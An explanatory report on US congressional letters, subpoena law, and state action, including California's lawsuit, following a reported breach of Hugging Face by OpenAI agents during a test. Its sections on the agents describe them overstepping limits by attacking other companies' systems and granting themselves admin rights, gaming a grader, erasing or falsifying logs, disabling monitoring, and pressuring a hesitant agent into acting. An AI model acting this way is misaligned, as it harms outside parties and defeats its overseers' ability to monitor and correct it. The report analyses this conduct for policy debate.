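If OpenAI had defied a subpoena, Hawley could have sought a criminal prosecution for contempt of Congress. Under section 192 of title 2 of the US Code, wilfully ignoring a congressional summons for testimony or papers is a misdemeanour punishable by one month to a year in jail. The law does not cover refusing to answer a letter, because a letter is not a summons.

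To have a case prosecuted, Hawley would have needed the approval of the full committee and then the full Senate. The committee had 15 members in 2025, so at least eight would have to attend, and most of those present would have to agree. If the Senate also approved, its presiding officer would send the case to the US attorney for the District of Columbia. The law describes bringing such a case to a grand jury as the US attorney's duty, but the Justice Department has long maintained that it can decline.

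The Senate rarely holds anyone in criminal contempt. In September 2024 it did so for the first time in more than 50 years, voting unanimously to refer Ralph de la Torre, the chief executive of the hospital company Steward Health Care, for prosecution after he defied a committee's subpoena. A conviction would also have done little for Hawley's inquiry, because it would punish the person who refused but would not produce the documents.

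A civil lawsuit would have suited Hawley better. Section 1365 of title 28 lets the Senate ask the federal district court in Washington to order someone to obey a subpoena. The Senate's lawyers can sue only after the full committee recommends the lawsuit and the Senate approves it. Anyone who defied the court's order could be fined or jailed until they complied. The section expressly covers subpoenas to individuals but is less clear about private companies, so Hawley would have been wise to address his subpoena to Altman personally.

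Civil enforcement is slow, though. In October 2015 the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed Carl Ferrer, chief executive of the classified advertising website Backpage. The Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to take him to court, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. On the same timetable, OpenAI would have faced a court order in about August 2027. The committee's current authority to spend money and employ staff expires on 28 February 2027, although the Senate normally renews it.

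Hawley's threat to issue a subpoena was therefore probably more useful to him than his chances in court. OpenAI also had a good reason to avoid a public fight. Stanciuc reports that on 9 September, the day Hawley wrote, the company was asking Congress for mandatory national safety rules, including written notice whenever a model got around security controls. OpenAI would have found it hard to argue for compulsory disclosure while defying a subpoena about the breach.

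### Whether a disaster-management panel can investigate OpenAI

Hawley's panel, the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census, seems an odd place to investigate an AI company. This has some legal importance because the Senate's rules let committees investigate matters within their jurisdiction. Someone on trial for contempt can argue that the committee had no authority over the subject, or that its questions were not relevant to a proper inquiry.

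Hawley has a good case for jurisdiction. The parent committee's rules name its three subcommittees without defining what each may investigate. The committee oversees most of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. If rogue agents shut down a water utility, both agencies would probably have to respond. Hawley's questions about banks, utilities and other critical infrastructure fit the committee's oversight role well.

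The panel's history also helps him, because it used to be a subcommittee on threats and spending oversight, according to the Census Project's *U.S. Senate Organizes Census Committees for the 119th Congress* (2025). Hawley emphasised homeland security in the title he chose for the September hearing, which the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's official hearing page, *Rogue AI* (2026), gives as "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The witnesses included an executive from Dragos, which protects industrial systems from hackers.

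Hawley's case is weaker on OpenAI's internal decisions. The Hugging Face breach was not a disaster in the ordinary sense, and the Senate had sent his own AI bill with Blumenthal to the Commerce Committee. The Senate resolution that authorises the Homeland Security committee's investigations begins with waste, fraud and mismanagement in government, which have little to do with a private company's testing policies. Versions of the resolution from earlier Congresses also covered crime that affects national safety, including computer fraud, which is much closer to the Hugging Face breach.

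Courts generally defer to Congress on such questions and ask mainly whether an inquiry could help it make laws. Hawley's planned liability bill would help show this, even if another committee handled the bill. Peters and Kim, the Democrats best placed to object, both took part in the September hearing. If OpenAI had challenged the subcommittee's jurisdiction, it would probably only have delayed Hawley.

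## Existential risk: how far the letters were about it

The Associated Press story about the letters opened by describing the senators as "worried about the existential risk posed by new artificial intelligence products". That was true of Hawley, but it doesn't match reporters' descriptions of Van Hollen's letter. The story didn't include Blumenthal, but the description would have been wrong about his letter too.

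The words "existential risk" seem to be Hawley's own. Kapko quotes him telling Altman that his investigation would cover "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products". The AP's story used nearly the same phrase for both senators.

### Three different dangers

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Loss of control means an AI system does things the people in charge of it don't want and can't promptly stop. An ordinary security failure happens when an intruder gets in through a software flaw or a leaked password. Companies often have such failures, and usually recover by fixing the flaw and changing the passwords.

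The Hugging Face breach was a security failure. It was also a loss of control, because OpenAI's agents attacked another company without being told to, and OpenAI did not work this out until 20 July. It is less clear how serious the loss of control was. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office counts the breach among "loss-of-control scenarios", while OpenAI wrote that its models were becoming capable of "real loss of control".

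The breach did not endanger humanity. The dispute is about whether briefly losing control of today's agents is a reason to expect that people will permanently lose control of later models.

### What each senator wrote

Hawley told Altman that more AI experts were warning about existential risks. According to Axios, he added that three Anthropic researchers had publicly estimated that week that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all human beings within a decade.

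Even so, the questions reporters described are about the breach, OpenAI's decisions and who is liable, and none is about extinction. Hawley seems to have raised extinction mainly to explain why a break-in at one startup deserved a Senate investigation. The researchers had posted their warnings only the day before, so he may well have added the passage to a nearly finished letter.

Blumenthal wrote on the same day as Hawley but did not use the term "existential risk" or mention extinction or the Anthropic researchers. He called the breach "unprecedented—and surreal" and warned that OpenAI's changes to Astra could be "detrimental to public safety". He asked about containment, disclosure and accountability.

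Blumenthal's letter leaves out extinction, but he may still take the risk seriously, since his bill with Hawley would have the government study threats to humanity's existence. Leaving it out probably helped him, because OpenAI could not dismiss a question about undisclosed incidents as speculation about the future.

Van Hollen's worries about monitoring Astra and about its hacking ability both relate to loss of control. Neither Jiemian News nor the AP quotes him on extinction, and the AP connects him to the subject only by saying that he cited the breach.

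### The three Anthropic researchers

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first".

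Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, then backed him in public.

| Researcher | Position | What he said | When it could happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Had just resigned from Anthropic | The people building AI believe it could kill everyone | By the end of the decade | None given |
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" | Within the next decade | More than 10%, as his personal view |
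| Samuel Marks | Leads an oversight research team at Anthropic | AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad | In the next few years | None given |

Hawley therefore credited one man's estimate to three people, one of whom had just left the company. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) may explain the mistake. It appeared on 9 September, the date of Hawley's letter, and introduced the posts as warnings from "three Anthropic researchers", but gave the figure only in a quotation from Hubinger. The error matters because three experts agreeing on a number would be better evidence than one.

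Hubinger's estimate is not unusual. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 10% when the question was specifically about this happening because people lost control of advanced AI. The second number should not be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. This suggests that experts' answers depend a lot on the wording and that no single percentage is very reliable.

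Hubinger said he was worried because Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend, and a superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". As evidence, he cited models from several developers that had hacked their way out of tests and into real companies. In these reports, he is the only one of the three who cites the summer's breaches.

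Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people in the industry had given similar warnings for years. But this one came just after OpenAI described its own agents attacking another company. On Sunday 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that a race to build AI that improves itself was risky. Two days later, on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

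Critics said that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract rules that would suit them as the dominant companies. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon had a good defense against this charge, telling Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested. Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic and could not make the same defense. But a desire to raise the company's valuation would not easily explain why its own head of alignment science would announce that it has no plan for controlling its future product.

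### How the argument runs

None of this explains why a break-in by agents cheating on a test should make anyone think about extinction. People who connect the two rely on roughly four claims:

1. The agents pursued goals that nobody had given them.
2. They coordinated with each other and hid what they were doing.
3. People failed to notice for weeks.
4. More capable models could do the same in places where the harm cannot be undone.

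### Whether the agents had goals of their own

The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI had told them to pass ExploitGym, and most of what they did was an attempt to pass it. METR and Redwood found that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test. The agents then spent days trying to get the automated marker to accept it.

OpenAI's explanation is that some agents had read the published paper and code for ExploitGym and concluded that the marker would check whether they had used the intended flaw, as well as whether they had the flag. OpenAI's own marker did not check which flaw they had used. Most of the agents already had the right flag, and many carried on attacking Hugging Face for days "for no improvement on evaluation score".

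The agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring them, not to gain money or power for its own sake. METR's finding is a good reason to reject the more lurid accounts of a machine rebellion. It is less reassuring about the danger, because an agent that will take whatever helps it reach an innocent goal can still do serious damage.

This happened at least once on a small scale. On 9 July an agent looking for ExploitGym answers took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another AI cloud platform. It found nothing useful but gained a base for later attacks. OpenAI also says that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began gathering credentials and access for the group. A more accurate claim, which is still enough to support the rest of the argument, is that the agents pursued their goal by means nobody had authorised and that some of them drifted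 away from it.

### The lowered safeguards

A stronger objection is that OpenAI had lowered its safeguards for the test, so the breach may reveal little about the AI that people use. OpenAI's own testing had suggested that ChatGPT's software and instructions could cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and the company reports a similar result for Codex, its coding tool.

This is a large effect, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says only that the rate "can" fall that far. If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack, about seven would have remained. Those seven might have given up without the others' help, but a single agent found and shared the 14 Hugging Face credentials.

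The computer scientist Cal Newport develops the objection furthest in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He argues that the danger comes from a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools, a model without its usual guardrails, few checks on what they may do, and days to run without supervision. Millions of programmers use ordinary coding agents without trouble, and Newport cites an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of records of this use that found no high-severity incidents. He proposes that the companies stop building the dangerous kind.

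OpenAI's account of its training runs suggests that the class is broader. The agent that first tried to break out through the package store, on 8 May, was filling in a spreadsheet. The agent that left the first note to others was looking for a protein database file. Another had to publish a post showing a particular time on a mock social media site. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself full administrator rights over the computer it was using and changed the time that way, and training rewarded it for this.

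These agents had ordinary office and research tasks, though they too were running inside OpenAI without all the protections of a public product. Newport is right that safeguards make a big difference, but developers are likely to keep running their newest and most capable models with fewer of them, because that is how they find out what the models can do.

### Coordination and concealment

The agents coordinated, though often badly. One complained on the message board that another agent's constant updates were blocking its work, and that requests to pause had gone unanswered. Some refused to take part. One agent saw that others were running code on Hugging Face's machines, called this "clearly unethical", and left. A few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

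But an agent's restraint could be easy to overcome. One agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission.

The evidence for concealment is more mixed. OpenAI found that agents had tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, and to plant malicious code where the grader ran, in order to fool it. But OpenAI saw "little evidence" of attempts to fool human reviewers, and the agents discussed their tricks openly in their chains of thought. OpenAI also observed agents trying to falsify the record of their actions, but none of these attempts changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

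This is a good reply to anyone who imagines the agents plotting against people, but it is a weaker reason to relax, because OpenAI now relies on monitors that are also automated. A model that has practised deceiving one program that judges its work may try to deceive another. It is also less comforting that the agents were open in their reasoning now that Astra writes out less of its reasoning.

### Whether people failed to notice

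OpenAI staff did notice, in late May and again on 27 June, so it is more accurate to say that people failed to understand or act for weeks.

OpenAI says it can fix this. It is extending its chain-of-thought monitoring and writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The rules may matter more than the monitoring, because the responders on 27 June already had an alarm and more would not have helped them much.

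Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that their agents would not swarm and escape from tests, and that outside researchers did not expect better security controls alone to prevent a repeat of the breach.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Everything so far supports a worry about loss of control. The argument for extinction also requires a much more capable model and a failure that people can't recover from. The breach offers little evidence about either. Hugging Face replaced its credentials and continued operating. Even the attacks on banks and utilities that Hawley asked about would be disasters, but a country could recover from them.

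OpenAI describes the breach as "an outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are too uneven.

His doubt was already hard to reconcile with the news. The day before he wrote, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). A mathematical proof is very different from a threat to humanity, but it makes it harder to argue that large groups of agents will stay mediocre. OpenAI's reference to a rare combination is not very reassuring either, because developers want their agents to handle hard tasks, persist and cooperate.

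The most plausible link between the breach and existential risk is the use of AI in AI research. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope more powerful models will work out how to make later models safe. A model that cheats when a task is too hard could produce safety research that only looks sound, and people might rely on that research while building a far more capable system. If they lost control of that system, they might not be able to shut it down and try again.

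This argument is coherent, and the cheating it depends on is well documented. But it also requires that companies accept such research without checking it properly, that the resulting system be powerful enough to defeat every attempt to stop it, and that the system have some reason to do things that kill people. The breach is strong evidence that a developer can lose control of its agents for days. It gives no basis for choosing between a 1% and a 10% chance of extinction, and Hubinger did not say he derived his figure from it.

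### The proposed ban

Bernie Sanders accepted the argument and wanted Congress to act on it. In the week of the letters, he announced a bill to ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Greg Casar, who had led the House Democrats' letters to OpenAI, was to sponsor the House version. Sanders relied heavily on the companies' admissions, telling the AP that their leaders "publicly acknowledge that they do not fully understand the technology". The Senate also had a briefing planned for 16 September, a week after Hawley and Blumenthal wrote.

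Sanders and Casar introduced the bill later that month as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

The title of Reason's article sums up one of the main objections. A list of precursors that covered products already in use would be a very blunt law. But a ban that applied only after someone had built a superintelligence would come too late, so any such law has to apply earlier. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. That seems the better target, because a model's cheating could do the most lasting damage at that step.

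The charge that AI companies want regulation to protect themselves from competitors is weak when applied to a ban, which would hit Anthropic and OpenAI first. It is stronger when applied to testing rules that small companies could not afford to follow. The White House's worry about losing ground to China is harder to answer, because an American ban would not bind Chinese developers. Supporters of a ban would need an agreement with China or a good reason to think the United States would be safer stopping alone.

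Newport rejects the existential argument but still wants Congress to step in, because he thinks agents like these can cause enormous harm without being superintelligent.

None of the three senators is known to have called for a ban in his letter. Hawley, who raised extinction, went on to propose making companies pay for the damage their agents do. That could discourage breaches like the one at Hugging Face, but it is a poor remedy for extinction because nobody would be left to sue. Van Hollen apparently did not mention extinction, but he came closer to Sanders's pause by demanding that OpenAI stop offering any model it could not show to be safe to monitor.

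## OpenAI's replies and what followed

OpenAI first answered the senators through the press. Its spokesperson Nate Evans told the Associated Press that the breach was an important moment for AI safety and a warning about what more capable AI could bring. He said the company had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report". ABC News carried the AP story, and CyberScoop received nearly the same statement.

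The report could not have settled the senators' questions. Hawley was already complaining about its redactions and wanted the underlying records. Van Hollen was asking about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing eight days after the report appeared. Blumenthal wanted to know when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee learned of the breaches. He also wanted an account of the German wiki, which OpenAI said did not belong in the report. The report partly answers his request for past incidents, but it is not a full list.

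### The three deadlines

Van Hollen's reported deadline passed on 17 September, Blumenthal's on 24 September and Hawley's on 1 October. No reply from OpenAI to any of the three has surfaced, though the company may have answered in private. No follow-up letter or subpoena from Hawley has surfaced either.

According to Stanciuc, Bernie Sanders had arranged a private Senate briefing for 16 September, the day before Van Hollen's deadline, at which a researcher who had investigated the breach was due to speak. On 29 September, Van Hollen's office was still publicising his call for OpenAI to reevaluate Astra's release. Hawley held his hearing on rogue agents on 30 September, the day before OpenAI's answers were due.

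The silence about Hawley's deadline is weak evidence of what he received, because congressional investigators often keep documents private during an inquiry. He could have received a lot or nothing. When Hawley opened the investigation, Stanciuc warned that congressional letters often produce documents that contain no answers. OpenAI's earlier exchange with House Democrats suggests that this could have happened here.

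### How OpenAI answered the House Democrats

In their letter of 10 August, Casar and 28 other House Democrats asked OpenAI 23 numbered questions, many in several parts. They requested answers by 24 August and the public release of OpenAI's logs of the breach. OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. By then it could cite its own report and the independent audit, both published on 26 August.

In its reply to Casar, OpenAI heavily cited material that was already public, and it released no logs. In his response of 2 September, Casar listed the material as a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, the company's blog post, the work by METR and Redwood, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog.

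OpenAI's reply said it was working on systems that could shut down a misbehaving model without waiting for a person, work it had already described in its own report. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) highlights this part of the reply. The article dates the reply to 2 September, the day Casar's office publicised it.

Casar called the reply insufficient, gave OpenAI until 15 September to answer in full, and listed the questions he thought were still open. Several overlap with questions the senators asked a week later.

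| Question Casar considered open | Closest request from the senators |
|---|---|
| How often OpenAI's models got onto the internet without authorisation | Blumenthal asked for a list of every escape |
| How often models used inside OpenAI exceeded their limits in the past year, and how many cases it disclosed | All three asked about other incidents; Blumenthal also asked why OpenAI had not disclosed the agents' use of other sites |
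| Whether OpenAI had identified every unauthorised action by the models | Blumenthal asked for every website and channel the agents had used |
| Reported cases of monitoring being disconnected in earlier tests | None specific, though Hawley wanted records of how OpenAI handled rogue activity |
| How OpenAI had rated the models under its Preparedness Framework, and whether the required safeguards were in place | Van Hollen asked what risk standard OpenAI had applied to Astra |
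| Whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency about the breach | Van Hollen asked whether OpenAI had evaluated Astra with federal agencies |
| The instructions and scoring incentives given to the models | Blumenthal asked whether the auditors had full access to the prompt logs |
| What became of the credentials and data the models took | None specific, though Hawley asked for exhaustive technical information |
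| Whether OpenAI would guarantee no recurrence, and pursue self-improving AI before it could | None reported |

Some of Casar's demands were hard to meet. No developer can honestly guarantee that its agents will never escape again, and raw logs of a break-in could help other attackers unless OpenAI removed the sensitive parts. But OpenAI did not provide a count of past incidents, even though one would not have helped attackers.

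Anthropic, like OpenAI, withheld its logs, and Rep. Greg Casar complained that the company had failed to answer most of his questions fully (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

If OpenAI treated the senators the same way, it would have sent Blumenthal links to the audit he was criticising and given Hawley the report whose redactions he had objected to.

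### The rules OpenAI asked for

On 9 September, the day Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI, the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Reuters reported that Congress was due to adjourn in December (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*).

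Lehane wanted the rules to cover only the handful of companies that build the most capable models. These companies would face common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity requirements and clear rules on reporting incidents. They would also have to monitor their models for misalignment, which he defined as pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries.

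Lehane's disclosure proposal would require a company to give notice only if its model got around *another organisation's* controls without authorisation and then materially accessed, altered or destroyed that organisation's protected systems or confidential information. The company would notify the affected parties, and the proposal does not mention Congress or the public. News reports make the proposal sound broader. Stanciuc described it as compulsory written notice when a model circumvents security controls.

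OpenAI's proposed rule would clearly cover the Hugging Face breach. It probably would not cover the German wiki incident, because anyone can edit the wiki, so agents that filled it with messages did not obviously break through anything. The rule also would not cover agents attacking OpenAI's own research network, as they did in July. OpenAI could therefore have followed the rule and still not disclosed the wiki incident, and its silence about that incident was one of Blumenthal's main complaints.

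Even prompt notice would have come late in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI did not connect its agents with the breach until four days after Hugging Face announced it. A duty to notify is of little use if the company does not know what its agents are doing, so the monitoring requirement is probably the more important half of the proposal.

OpenAI also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, but Lehane said the company was still working out which incidents should count.

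OpenAI and Blumenthal were fairly close on independent checks, since both wanted the law to require them. OpenAI's proposal would also fill a gap in Blumenthal and Hawley's bill, which does not require developers to report incidents. But Lehane did not mention the bill's fines, and he did not endorse it or any other federal bill by name.

Lehane also moved closer to Van Hollen's position. He wrote that developers should have to show that they have effective safeguards, and that governments should agree on when development must slow or stop. He did not say who could order a company to withdraw a model. The Next Web points out that the European Commission has had this power over general-purpose models on the EU market since 2 August. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain incidents, but the bill was still in committee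 in early September.

Hawley got the least. Lehane's post does not discuss who should pay when an agent causes damage.

The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argued that large laboratories already did everything on OpenAI's list, so the rules would burden smaller competitors much more than OpenAI. The claim about smaller competitors seems weak, because Lehane explicitly exempted startups and developers far from the frontier, though a small company that caught up would have to comply.

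The first part is stronger, but a law that only repeats what OpenAI already does would still have some value, because OpenAI can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient. The article also overstates what OpenAI requested by including mandatory alignment checks before deployment. Lehane said only that the company had introduced such a check for Astra.

### What critics thought of Hawley's investigation

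Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), an open letter of 31 July signed by dozens of organisations and several academics, had already asked Congress to open an investigation immediately. It argued that the public should be protected by law rather than by promises based on goodwill. It also asked Congress to consider stronger legal safeguards and independent oversight, while leaving states free to adopt tougher protections.

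Hawley's investigation met the first demand almost six weeks later. Common Dreams reported the reaction in *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026), whose headline adds that the investigation was "Only a Start". That is fair by the standard of the July letter, because an investigation can reveal what OpenAI's leaders knew but cannot impose rules on the company.

### The states and California's lawsuit

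State officials had stronger tools than the senators and used them sooner. In early August, 15 Republican state attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve its records and told the company that it "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection and data privacy laws. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) identifies Iowa's Brenna Bird as the group's leader. Stanciuc reports that 42 attorneys general also opened a broader inquiry.

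A request to preserve records makes it much harder for a company to explain later why any are missing, because courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence when it has good reason to expect a case. The request does not require the company to hand the records over.

California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th, the day of Hawley's hearing. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and for-profit arms, in San Francisco Superior Court.

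California already had an AI safety law, SB 53, but the breach fell outside its rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Bonta relied on two older and much broader laws. One bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other lets the state act against public nuisances, which interfere with rights shared by a community or a large number of people.

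Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments properly and misled the public about safety. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Casar had asked for figures like these in August, and all three senators had asked about other incidents in September.

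"Lost control" is the complaint's description, and the incidents counted may range from an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website to the breach itself. Even so, OpenAI was evidently able to count them when a state with subpoena power asked.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two later disclosures that Bonta cites. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This may partly answer Casar's question about disconnected monitoring, though it is unclear whether these were the same cases. A month later, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable, which supports Van Hollen's worry about Astra.

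OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the company's published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed breaches, but that is a poor answer to the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew at the time.

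Bonta wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices. He also wants the company to repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations, and he wants each defendant to pay a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, which would hardly matter to OpenAI. The sum could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement separately. The court orders would probably matter more than the penalties.

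The lawsuit's main value to anyone who wanted answers to the senators' questions is discovery, the stage at which each side can make the other disclose evidence. California can demand internal messages, require written answers under oath and question OpenAI's employees in person. If the company refuses, the state can ask the judge to order it to comply. Hawley would need a subpoena and then a vote of the whole Senate to seek such an order.

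Discovery could therefore produce the messages from June and July that Hawley wanted. But OpenAI can first ask the court to dismiss the case, and can object to requests that fall outside California's claims. Judges often let companies keep trade secrets confidential, and much of what the parties exchange stays private unless someone uses it in court. A settlement could also end the case before any of that evidence became public.

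### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but noted that it would still need President Trump's signature (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, November 2026). Congressional investigations do not need his signature, so the election could affect them much sooner.

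The majority party chairs every committee and subcommittee, so Hawley will lose the chairmanship he used to open his investigation. He can still write letters and question witnesses, but he will not be able to initiate subpoenas or schedule hearings, so his investigation will continue only if a Democratic chair supports it.

Andy Kim, the subcommittee's ranking member, took part in Hawley's September hearing and is the obvious successor if the panel survives in its present form. Parties can reshuffle their committee posts when a new Congress begins, so no succession is certain.

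Blumenthal could gain the most. He is the ranking member of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations and is well placed to chair it again, as he did in 2023 and 2024. The subcommittee is much better suited to investigating a company than a panel on disaster management is. As chair, he could ask OpenAI his seven questions again and back them with a subpoena, and Hawley's support would make the inquiry bipartisan, which the September letters were not.

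Van Hollen could become chair of the appropriations subcommittee that funds NIST, which would give him more say over the agency's budget for testing models like Astra.

In the House, Ogles will lose the chair of the cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez is the natural candidate to replace him. She signed both the bipartisan request for a briefing and Casar's much more demanding letter of 10 August. Casar sits on the House Oversight Committee. If either committee subpoenas OpenAI for answers to the questions it left open, the company may find it harder to respond with links to its own reports.
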